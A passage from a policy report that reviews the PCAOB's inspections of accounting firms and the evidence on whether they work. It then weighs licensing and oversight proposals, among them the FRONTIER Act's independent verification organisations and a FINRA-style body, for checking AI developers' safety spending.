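The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, although the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. A levy on companies will provide $306 million of its $362.1 million budget for 2026, according to Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Because the law requires companies to pay the levy, an accounting firm that dislikes its inspection can't withhold payment the way the profession did in 2000.

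The act also barred auditors from most consulting for the companies they audit, and it made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts. It required auditors of larger companies to report on internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of the accounts. An equivalent report for safety spending would cover the controls on project labels.

### An inspection of KPMG

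The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, mostly of accounts for 2024. Inspectors picked 48 of them because something about the company or the audit looked risky, and 12 at random. A special team reviewed the other four to study current concerns, such as audit work that KPMG sent to offshore service centres. The inspectors read only part of each audit, usually the part most likely to be wrong. They looked at revenue in 43 of the audits and at inventory in 20.

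The firm gets a draft of the inspection report before publication and has 30 days to challenge it with the board. The firm then has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review the final findings. The finished report has a public part and a confidential part.

| Part | What it covers | Result for KPMG |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits with too little evidence for the auditor's opinion | 8 of 64 |
| I.B | Other breaches of the standards | Various, including an audit report that described procedures KPMG hadn't performed |
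| I.C | Possible breaches of independence rules | One that inspectors found and 19 that KPMG reported, seven of them investments in audit clients |
| II | Weaknesses in the firm's quality control | Confidential for at least 12 months |

Two of the eight audits in Part I.A had problems that could easily occur with safety spending. In one, the client had recorded some costs as assets. KPMG did not test whether the client had incurred those costs, or whether they belonged among its assets, which was the question at WorldCom. In the other, the client had hired a specialist to value some assets. KPMG tested the main assumptions by reading the specialist's memo and comparing some of the assumptions with the client's own policy. An auditor who accepted a safety project after reading the researchers' memo would be doing much the same.

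A company's accounts can be correct even if its audit has a deficiency in Part I.A. For example, a warehouse may be full even if the auditor never checked it. None of the findings on these eight audits led a client to restate its accounts or KPMG to change an opinion. In each of the two previous years, one client corrected an error in connection with an inspection.

Inspectors often can't tell whether a company's accounts are wrong, because they see only the auditor's files and what the company has published, and have no direct access to its managers or books. Inspectors of safety-spending audits would also need access to the developer's records, since the auditor's file might not contain the researchers' code.

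### Did inspections make audits better?

Congress made many reforms at once in 2002, and Andersen's collapse had already frightened other firms, so comparing audits before and after that year doesn't show what inspections achieved. Researchers have instead looked for auditors and companies whose exposure to inspections differed from their exposure to the other reforms.

DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, studied firms that audited fewer than 100 public companies. More than 600 of them left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those that left had worse peer reviews and inspection reports than those that stayed, and were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken the PCAOB's rules. The auditors that replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might not survive. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections had raised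 quality by driving out bad auditors. This is plausible, but the act's other costs could also have led small firms with two or three public clients to give them up.

Foreign companies listed in the United States allow a cleaner comparison because they came under American securities law wherever their auditors worked. Some governments, including China's, kept PCAOB inspectors out, while others let them in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that clients might not survive and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

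The comparison is imperfect because countries that refused inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits. China let inspectors in during 2022, and they found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined, at KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. This fits Lamoreaux's results, although eight audits is a very small sample.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) is probably the best attempt to separate the effect of inspections from that of the rest of the act. Companies came under the new oversight at different times, depending on who audited them and when their financial year ended, so the study could compare companies already under oversight with those that came under it later. Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news once oversight had begun, which suggests that investors trusted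 the figures more. But the price reaction measures what investors believed, and they could have been too trusting.

*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2020) studied companies that weren't listed in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB inspected because of other clients. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act didn't apply to these companies, but they still raised additional outside capital worth about 1% of their assets after the inspections, presumably because lenders and investors had more confidence in their accounts.

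*Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies didn't seem to use PCAOB reports when choosing an auditor, although they had paid attention to the old peer reviews. One likely reason is that peer reviewers published an overall verdict on an audit firm's quality control, while the PCAOB keeps its criticisms confidential.

The act was also expensive, though mostly for reasons other than inspections. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which they had to report on internal controls. The requirement made reported earnings more cautious, but it raised audit fees and on balance reduced small companies' market value.

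The evidence that inspections improve ordinary audits is fairly good. Most of the measured gains came from auditors who did more work or stood up to their clients. Inspections of safety spending, like liability, should therefore do more to stop auditors from skipping checks than from misjudging research.

### Stolen lists and slow discipline

Inspections work only if firms don't know which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2015 KPMG, which had been getting poor inspection results, hired a PCAOB employee who brought along confidential lists of the KPMG audits due for inspection. PCAOB staff leaked more lists over the next two years, and one of those involved hoped for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the 2016 list to re-review the chosen audits and improve the files before inspectors arrived.

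The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner who had received a tip reported it. In 2019 the firm paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the stolen lists and over cheating by its auditors on internal training tests. An auditor of safety spending faces a similar risk that its sample of computing jobs could leak to the developer, especially if the auditor's staff hope to work there.

Discipline has often been slow and light. The act keeps PCAOB disciplinary cases secret until they end, unless everyone involved agrees to open them, so an accused firm can benefit from delaying its case. One small firm, Gately & Associates, issued 29 more audit reports while it fought charges that investors in the audited companies didn't know about.

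*How an Agency You've Never Heard Of Is Leaving the Economy at Risk* (Project On Government Oversight, 2019) counted 808 seriously deficient audits that inspectors had found at the four largest American firms. Over more than a decade, the PCAOB had brought 18 cases against those firms or their staff, with fines totalling $6.5 million. That is very few cases, even though a deficiency isn't necessarily misconduct. Later boards imposed larger fines, including the record $25 million that KPMG's Dutch firm paid in 2024 for cheating on training tests.

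The law also lets the PCAOB publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. On 1 September 2026, it published such criticisms from two older reports (PCAOB, 2026). The rule gives firms a reason to fix problems, but investors may rely on a badly run firm for a year without knowing. Inspection reports also refer to clients by letter, so shareholders can't find out whether theirs was the company with the untested assets.

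### Who controls the board

A small Nevada accounting firm that received a critical inspection report helped bring the most important legal challenge to the PCAOB. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act let the SEC remove board members only for good cause, and the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control over the board. The court struck down the board members' protection and left the rest of the PCAOB intact.

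The SEC has since been able to replace board members at will. It removed the chairman in 2021, and another left in July 2025 at the SEC's request. That year the House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate took out the provision.

JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor and that three of the other four members are also new. The board's 2026 budget is 9.4% smaller than the previous year's, and its members' pay fell by roughly half. Staff numbers were due to fall from 864 to 817 over the year. These cuts don't necessarily weaken inspections, since the PCAOB had routinely spent less than its budget. But the SEC can both replace the board and cut its budget.

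The new board wants to change what inspectors look at. Logothetis argues that reviewing a few dozen audits is a poor way to learn how a firm works. He wants inspectors to start from the firm's system of quality control and use individual audits to test it. Many accounting firms agree. One of them, RSM, told the board that inspectors should examine auditors' judgement and not "documentation formalities", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

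The new approach could make inspections less public, because criticisms of individual audits are published and criticisms of quality control usually aren't. Logothetis says the board doesn't intend this. The board also promises clearer and faster reports in its draft plan for 2026–2030 (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026–2030, seeks public feedback*).

### The results of August 2026

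The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the four largest firms fell through most of the 2010s and rose again in the early 2020s, as Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* recounts. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found problems in 39% of audits in 2024, down from nearly half in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). The latest reports on the six largest firms appeared on 13 August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates by year of inspection:

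| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **These four together** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes the fall to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains all of it. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17%. He puts the odds that chance alone produced the drop to 8% at about 1 in 14,000.

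Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings after firms objected, but admits that this is speculation. One clue is that all four reports had the same date in 2025, while in 2026 the one on EY came two months after those on KPMG and Deloitte. The PCAOB also didn't publish a study of the improvement, though it had published one the year before. EY had the largest drop of the four, and Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work there. Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about EY.

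Other explanations are possible. The calculation assumes that the audits inspected in 2024 and 2025 were comparable, but inspectors choose most audits based on risk and change their priorities every year. The PCAOB warns against comparing years. At KPMG, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 22% of the audits they chose based on risk between 2023 and 2025, and in 11% of the rest. In 2025 they found none in the 12 audits they chose at random, but with so few audits the true rate could have been as high as 22%.

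BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, which is consistent with either better auditing or more lenient inspectors. Outsiders can't tell which because the law keeps draft inspection reports and the firms' objections confidential. A body that inspected auditors of safety spending could avoid this doubt by choosing more of its sample at random and publishing how many findings it dropped after an auditor objected.

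### QC 1000

The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026. It requires a firm to identify what could go wrong in its audits, put safeguards in place, evaluate them every year and report the result to the PCAOB. It replaces rules that the auditing profession wrote before the board existed, as CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard* notes. The PCAOB therefore spent more than twenty years inspecting firms against quality rules it hadn't written.

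The board adopted QC 1000 in 2024 and originally meant it to start in December 2025. After firms complained that they needed more time, it postponed the start by a year (CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*). On 9 September 2026 the new board cut the standard back, and the SEC approved the changes on 2 November, according to Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. The PCAOB (2026) lists them in its announcement:

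- firms that do no work under PCAOB standards no longer have to design a quality control system;
- firms can choose the date of their yearly evaluation, and have to keep the records for five years instead of seven;
- a firm that discovers a mistake in one audit has to look for similar ones elsewhere only if the mistake was serious enough to undermine a conclusion;
- large firms no longer need an outsider to review their evaluation of their own quality control.

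The outside reviewer caused the most argument. Firms that audit more than 100 public companies would have had to appoint at least one. Some firms told the PCAOB that they couldn't find qualified people. Logothetis argued that the reviewer would be a weak safeguard because the firm would choose and pay the reviewer and could remove them, as Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*.

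The board's investor advisers wanted to keep the outside reviewer role, partly because private equity firms are buying into accounting. George Botic, the only member left from the old board, voted for the package but was disappointed to lose the reviewer. He doubted the cost would trouble the five firms with more than 500 such clients.

Logothetis is right about who chooses the reviewer, but that is an equally good argument for letting someone else choose. The same applies to the second engineer who might recheck an accounting firm's classification of safety projects. If the firm picks that engineer, it will probably pick one who tends to agree with it.

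### Would this work for safety spending?

The PCAOB started with several advantages that an inspector of safety spending would lack. One was that the profession already had auditing standards, which the board adopted in 2003, so its inspectors could measure audits against them from the start. For every deficiency in Part I.A of the KPMG report, the inspectors cite the numbered paragraph of the standards that the firm violated.

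Part of such a rulebook already exists for safety spending. Under the ordinary attestation standards, an inspector could fault an auditor who never compared job logs with chip purchases, or who tested a sample too small to support the conclusion. But without a settled definition of safety research, inspectors could check only whether the auditor had documented each classification, not whether it was correct, so audit firms would learn to improve their documentation rather than their judgments.

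The PCAOB also has many audits to compare. It examined 256 at the four largest firms in 2025, enough that a fall in the deficiency rate from 20% to 8% is unlikely to be chance. The six companies in the White House accord would produce only six attestations a year. Even if a fifth of all such attestations were seriously deficient, inspectors who read all six would find no serious deficiencies in about one year out of four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Calling a client "Company C" also wouldn't protect its identity, because readers would have only six companies to choose from.

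Inspectors could address this by comparing individual computing jobs instead of whole attestations. If they reclassified 100 jobs from each developer, they would have 600 decisions a year to compare and could see whether one auditor was consistently more generous than the rest. The decisions wouldn't be fully independent, since a single bad rule could affect every job at one company, but they would still be much more informative than six opinions.

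Money should be the easiest of these conditions to meet. An office costing $15 million a year would need $2.5 million from each of the six developers, a trivial amount for companies of their size. A levy set by law would stop them from withholding the money, but with only six payers, each would have more influence than any one of the thousands of companies that fund the PCAOB.

A levy offers less protection from politicians. In January 2026 the SEC approved an 18.4% cut in the PCAOB's levy, according to *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026). Congress could set a minimum budget by law, but the *Free Enterprise Fund* ruling would make it hard to protect the people in charge from dismissal in the same way.

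Giving the job to the PCAOB would avoid creating a new body, but the board's legal authority covers little of the work. It oversees audits of public companies, and the audits and compliance reports of brokers registered with the SEC.

| Who reports on the safety spending, and how | Would the PCAOB inspect the work? |
|---|---|
| An accounting firm, in a voluntary attestation for a private developer | No |
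| An accounting firm, in a separate attestation that a public company puts on its website | No |
| The auditor of a public company's accounts, if the accounts include the figure | Yes, if inspectors happen to choose that part of the audit |
| A technical auditor such as METR | No, because only accounting firms can register |

QC 1000 wouldn't fill the gap, because it covers work under the PCAOB's standards, and a voluntary attestation would normally follow the AICPA's. The route in the third row is the only one that needs no new law. It would still require the developer to put safety spending in its audited accounts, and Anthropic's share filing suggests companies won't do that unless they have to.

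Congress has expanded the PCAOB's authority before. Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud came to light in 2008, used an audit firm with one active accountant. For years that firm had told the AICPA that it did no audits, so nobody reviewed its work. In 2010 Congress gave the PCAOB power over the auditors of all registered brokers. Those auditors also examine or review brokers' reports on their own compliance with the rules, so PCAOB inspectors already have experience with attestations.

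In 2025 the PCAOB inspected 103 broker audits by 61 firms, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). Two-thirds still had faults, down from more than three-quarters the year before (Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)). Results for compliance examinations improved at the largest firms, while the less thorough reviews stayed about as bad as before (Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Annual Report on Interim Inspections of Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026)). Sixteen years after Congress extended the board's powers, the inspection programme for brokers' auditors is still officially temporary. Logothetis hopes to make it permanent by early 2027.

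## Proposals for licensing and overseeing AI auditors

The PCAOB has no power over technical auditors such as METR, and as of the end of 2026 no other federal agency licenses auditors of AI developers. Desai points out that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two of the six signatories could therefore meet this commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

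Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work. Such rules would also benefit Desai's firm, Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and could meet them more easily than a new competitor. The criticism is still sound, because none of the accord's four commitments sets qualifications for the auditor.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) summarizes plans by legislators, companies and researchers for the rules that AI auditing lacks. The most detailed plan is a bill in Congress that would license some auditors.

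### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would oversee two kinds of outside check.

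| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own published safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices good enough? |
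| Who does it | A third party with "demonstrated competence", but no licence | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |

The developer has to publish a redacted version of either report within 30 days. The largest developers need both checks.

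For the compliance audit, "demonstrated competence" includes experience of employing or hiring people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that had hired a couple of these people might qualify. The auditor and the audited company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The report has to list everyone who worked on the audit, so readers would know who made the technical judgements, which they can't learn from an accountant's clean report.

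The rules on records are weaker. The developer can stop the auditors from copying documents or taking notes, and nothing requires the auditors to keep working papers. If officials tried to review these auditors' work as grant audits were reviewed in 2007, they might find few records to examine. IVOs, by contrast, must keep their supporting material for at least five years.

An IVO has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a chatbot's benefits outweigh a small chance of fifty deaths. An accountant bound by attestation standards would probably have to decline an engagement that used this criterion.

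The reporting rules are much stricter. After each report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. If an IVO later learns that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. The government receives each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't suppress it. However, the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft first.

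The bill's prospects are uncertain. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI endorsed the bill's third-party reviews that month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record from early September, lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees. Binding AI safeguards also stalled in Congress during September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

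Assessments would take time to begin even if the bill passed quickly. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO got its licence at the end of 2027, developers could wait until the end of 2028 to hire one.

### Getting a licence

Under the bill, an applicant for an IVO licence sends the Under Secretary a plan that describes its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The bill doesn't require staff to pass an exam or hold a degree. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only if every element of the plan is adequate, and can ask panels of experts for advice. This avoids fixing today's methods in law, but it makes the standard for competence depend on one official.

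IVOs would have to disclose their funding and revenue, check their own staff and leaders for conflicts, and demonstrate independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". Read literally, that last condition would disqualify any organisation that depends on fees from AI companies, as IVOs normally would. The Under Secretary would therefore have to decide how much of its income an IVO can take from one developer. The explicit bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result apply only to compliance auditors, so the Under Secretary would have to write equivalent rules for IVOs.

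An IVO can subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, who must meet the same requirements on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The IVO remains responsible for the whole assessment. Its lead partner signs a certification that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed the rules.

The developer chooses its IVO, which Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers a strength. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. King argues that no developer would want an IVO known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charged more. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, similarly wants competing verifiers who are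 accountable for real-world outcomes.

Competition would probably make assessments faster and cheaper. It could also make them lenient, as happened with the pollution auditors in Gujarat, since a developer may want an IVO that is easy to satisfy. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events.

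### When an IVO loses its licence

The main safeguard against a lenient IVO is the threat of losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO didn't follow the plan or its legal duties, if its methods became obsolete, or if it lost its independence. The IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified fails to meet the standard for mitigating catastrophic risk. In that case, it can keep the licence only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the model failed because the developer didn't apply the remedy.

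This gives an IVO a good reason to report problems, but perhaps not the rare and terrible ones. Suppose an IVO expects its licence to bring $20 million in future profit, $5 million of it from one developer. Its engineers find a weakness in that developer's safeguards. If reporting it makes the developer 10 percentage points more likely to switch to another IVO, the report costs an expected $500,000. Silence costs more than that only if the chance of losing the licence over it exceeds

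$500,000 ÷ $20 million = 2.5%

An IVO that considered only money would therefore stay silent about a weakness with a 1% chance of being discovered, even though a 1% chance of fifty deaths is well worth a warning to the public.

A model can fail the standard without causing a disaster, so the chance of discovery depends partly on how much the government checks. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, but doesn't require any. If a second IVO repeated a fifth of all assessments and caught half of the concealed weaknesses, the chance of discovery would rise to about 10%, and the expected cost of staying silent would be $2 million.

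An IVO could also protect itself by warning about everything. A report with fifty recommendations would probably include the one that mattered, and few developers would carry out all fifty. Developers would find such an IVO expensive and might replace it. The bill doesn't prevent this, even straight after a critical report. Requiring developers to get the Under Secretary's permission before changing IVOs would remove much of the pressure on IVOs to stay silent. It would also make excessive warnings safer for the IVO, so the Under Secretary would need to check whether the recommendations were useful.

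The threat of revocation is also less credible if there are few IVOs. If one IVO assessed four of the six companies in the accord, revoking its licence would leave four developers looking for a new assessor at the same time. Revocation is compulsory once the Under Secretary finds that a model failed, so a reluctant official would avoid making that finding. A yearly GAO report on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs would at least show Congress if there were too few.

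### What an IVO could be sued for

A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model that it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would have to prove this with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the rules could not be found guilty of wilful misconduct.

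This is broader than the conditional safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues suggest. A negligent IVO could lose its licence but would not have to pay anything. The bill bans IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation apply only to developers. General laws against lying to the federal government would presumably still cover an IVO.

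The immunity wouldn't help an IVO that attested to a false safety spending ratio, because investors who sued when the true figure came out would be claiming for a fall in the share price rather than for harm from a catastrophe. An IVO could therefore face more liability for attesting to an overstated ratio than for missing a weakness that led to a hundred deaths, and it might refuse to attest to spending as a result.

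### A spending figure that nobody checks

The bill already defines a spending total that could be the denominator of a safety spending ratio. "AI-related development expenditures" are amounts paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The bill uses the total only to decide which developers it covers, and doesn't separate security, evaluation or any other safety work from the rest.

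It also has no rule on who verifies the total. Developers must file a yearly statement with the Under Secretary, but it covers their names, addresses, owners and contacts, not their spending. The Under Secretary would presumably have to rely on published accounts, which don't use this definition, and on what the developers say.

The developer in an earlier example booked $1.2 billion a year of model training as the cost of serving customers, so over three years it would report $9 billion of R&D spending instead of $12.6 billion. If its other entries fit the bill's definition, it would fall below the $10 billion threshold and wouldn't need an IVO, however high its revenue. The same false entry would also inflate its safety spending ratio by understating the total.

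King notes a related loophole. A developer needs an IVO only if it exceeds both the spending and the revenue thresholds, so a research company with nothing to sell yet could spend well over $10 billion without needing one. King would apply the requirement to developers that exceed either threshold.

The definition would be useful for a ratio in that it covers only amounts paid or incurred, so a developer couldn't value its safety team's chips at the price customers would have paid. But it seems to count equipment in full when it is bought. Suppose a developer buys three years' worth of chips for $4.5 billion in the first year and spends $1.5 billion a year on everything else, including staff. Safety gets 12% of the chips and $240 million of the other spending each year.

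| Period | Safety spending | Total spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $780 million | $6 billion | 13% |
| Second year | $240 million | $1.5 billion | 16% |
| Third year | $240 million | $1.5 billion | 16% |
| All three years | $1.26 billion | $9 billion | 14% |

With a legal minimum of 15%, the developer would fail in the first year and pass in the next two, although its research never changed. It would fail over the three years combined. Spreading the cost of the chips over their useful life would avoid the problem, as would measuring the ratio over the 36 months that the bill uses for its thresholds.

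### What an IVO would need to attest a ratio

An IVO's assessment covers a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation. It might well comment on a safety team that was short of computing power, but the bill gives it neither the job of calculating a ratio nor the rules for doing so. Congress would have to add at least:

- a definition of safety spending, with rules for dual-purpose work, shared computing and the year in which a cost belongs;
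- a duty for developers to calculate the ratio and file it;
- a right for IVOs to see ledgers, payroll and job logs, since their present access extends only to what they reasonably need to assess risk;
- minimum evidence, such as the number of chip-hours to sample and a second engineer's independent classification;
- a ground for revoking the licence that fits spending, such as invented hours or missing logs, because no model fails a safety standard merely because someone miscounted;
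- a fine for IVOs that knowingly sign a false figure.

The subcontracting rule would let an IVO hire an accounting firm to check the costs, the reverse of an accounting firm hiring an engineer. The IVO would have to judge the accountants' work, which should be easier than an accountant judging machine learning research. But the accounting firm would have to meet the IVO's conflict-of-interest rules, and firms that resell developers' models might not.

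The unlicensed compliance auditors could check a ratio sooner, without any of these additions. A developer must follow its published framework, and a yearly audit checks whether it did. If OpenAI had put its 20% pledge in such a framework, an auditor would have had to examine it, and a breach could have led to fines. The auditor would still have struggled with the pledge's wording. A developer could also avoid this check by leaving such promises out of its framework, or by deleting one and publishing a justification within 30 days. The Under Secretary might be able to prevent this by requiring frameworks to include a figure for safety resources.

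The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about outside audits, attestations or disclosures related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets. A state might still be able to order developers to spend 15% on safety, but it probably couldn't require an independent check that they had.

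### An auditor of auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, one official would license IVOs and could ask for their files, but nobody would have to inspect those files regularly. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to do that job, modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have final approval over its standards, and the body could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. Unlike the PCAOB, it would cover technical auditors.

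Brundage and colleagues also want organisations that evaluate AI to set up an accreditation programme, with several levels and endorsements for specialties. Checking how a developer uses its computing power could be one specialty. An accreditation body run by evaluators could start without a new law, but it would have the same weakness as the accountants' old peer reviews.

They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of audit quality and make the results public. This could start at once. A study of randomly sampled audit files, like the one of American grant audits, would show Congress how much supervision auditors need. Philanthropists would be its best funders, because an AI company has an interest in whether its own auditor looks careless.

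Critics of the permanent body could point out that the PCAOB is exposed to political pressure and has been slow to replace old rules. Brundage and colleagues want the new body to innovate as quickly as private companies do. Leaving the standards to the nonprofit and having the government only approve them should help, but every revision would still have to wait for that approval.

### A FINRA for AI

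Most American stockbrokers belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the SEC's supervision. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the idea of copying it for AI spread quickly. Thomas proposed it in April 2026, Google adopted a version in June, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis published his own version in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

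Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Thomas considers enforcement the least developed part of such plans, since they don't specify who checks compliance or what happens when a developer disputes a finding.

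In Thomas's own design, the body's technical staff would draft rules, its board would approve them, and a government agency would make the final decision. If the body failed to produce a rule the agency had requested, the agency could write it. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, making it less dependent on any one developer and allowing it to pay engineers around $1 million a year.

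Such a body's staff would examine developers rather than oversee their auditors, which makes it closer to a bank examiner than to the PCAOB. FINRA's staff already check whether brokers hold the minimum capital the law requires, so examining a safety spending ratio would be a natural extension. Thomas would also let the body license the safety officers who sign off a developer's evaluations. If the same officers had to sign the developer's project labels, an officer who signed a false label could lose a credential they need for their next job.

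The body could order extra testing or stricter monitoring, while the government would handle large fines and suspensions. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The government must be involved partly because American courts limit the power a private body can exercise alone. In 2024, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

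| Proposal | Who sets the standards | Who pays | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary, who also approves each IVO's methods | The developer, which chooses its own IVO | The Under Secretary revokes licences; courts fine developers |
| Auditor of auditors | A nonprofit, with government approval | A mix of companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers for the first studies | The nonprofit withdraws accreditation |
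| FINRA-style body (Thomas's version) | The body, with government approval | A levy on suppliers of computing power | The body for lesser violations, the government for major ones |

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding of such a body to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their securities. They also warn that access to models still depends on each company's consent, that most people able to test models work for the developers, and that the science of testing isn't settled. They think a majority of independent board members wouldn't fully protect the body, because those members' interests can change.

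Thomas answers the worry about industry control partly by arguing that each developer wants its competitors examined, so some company will always support enforcing a given rule. This rivalry would help enforce a safety spending minimum once "safety" was defined, because a developer that really spent 15% would resent a rival that faked it. But it wouldn't help in writing that definition. Every developer would find the minimum easier to meet if "safety" covered more of its product work, so the industry's board members would have little reason to disagree.

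Nguyen and colleagues would keep AI companies' money out of setting standards and spend it on shared testing equipment instead. A standard for a safety spending ratio would be fairly easy to fund without that money. Drafting a definition and having a few experts test it on several hundred projects would cost far less than testing models, so a foundation or Congress could pay for it.
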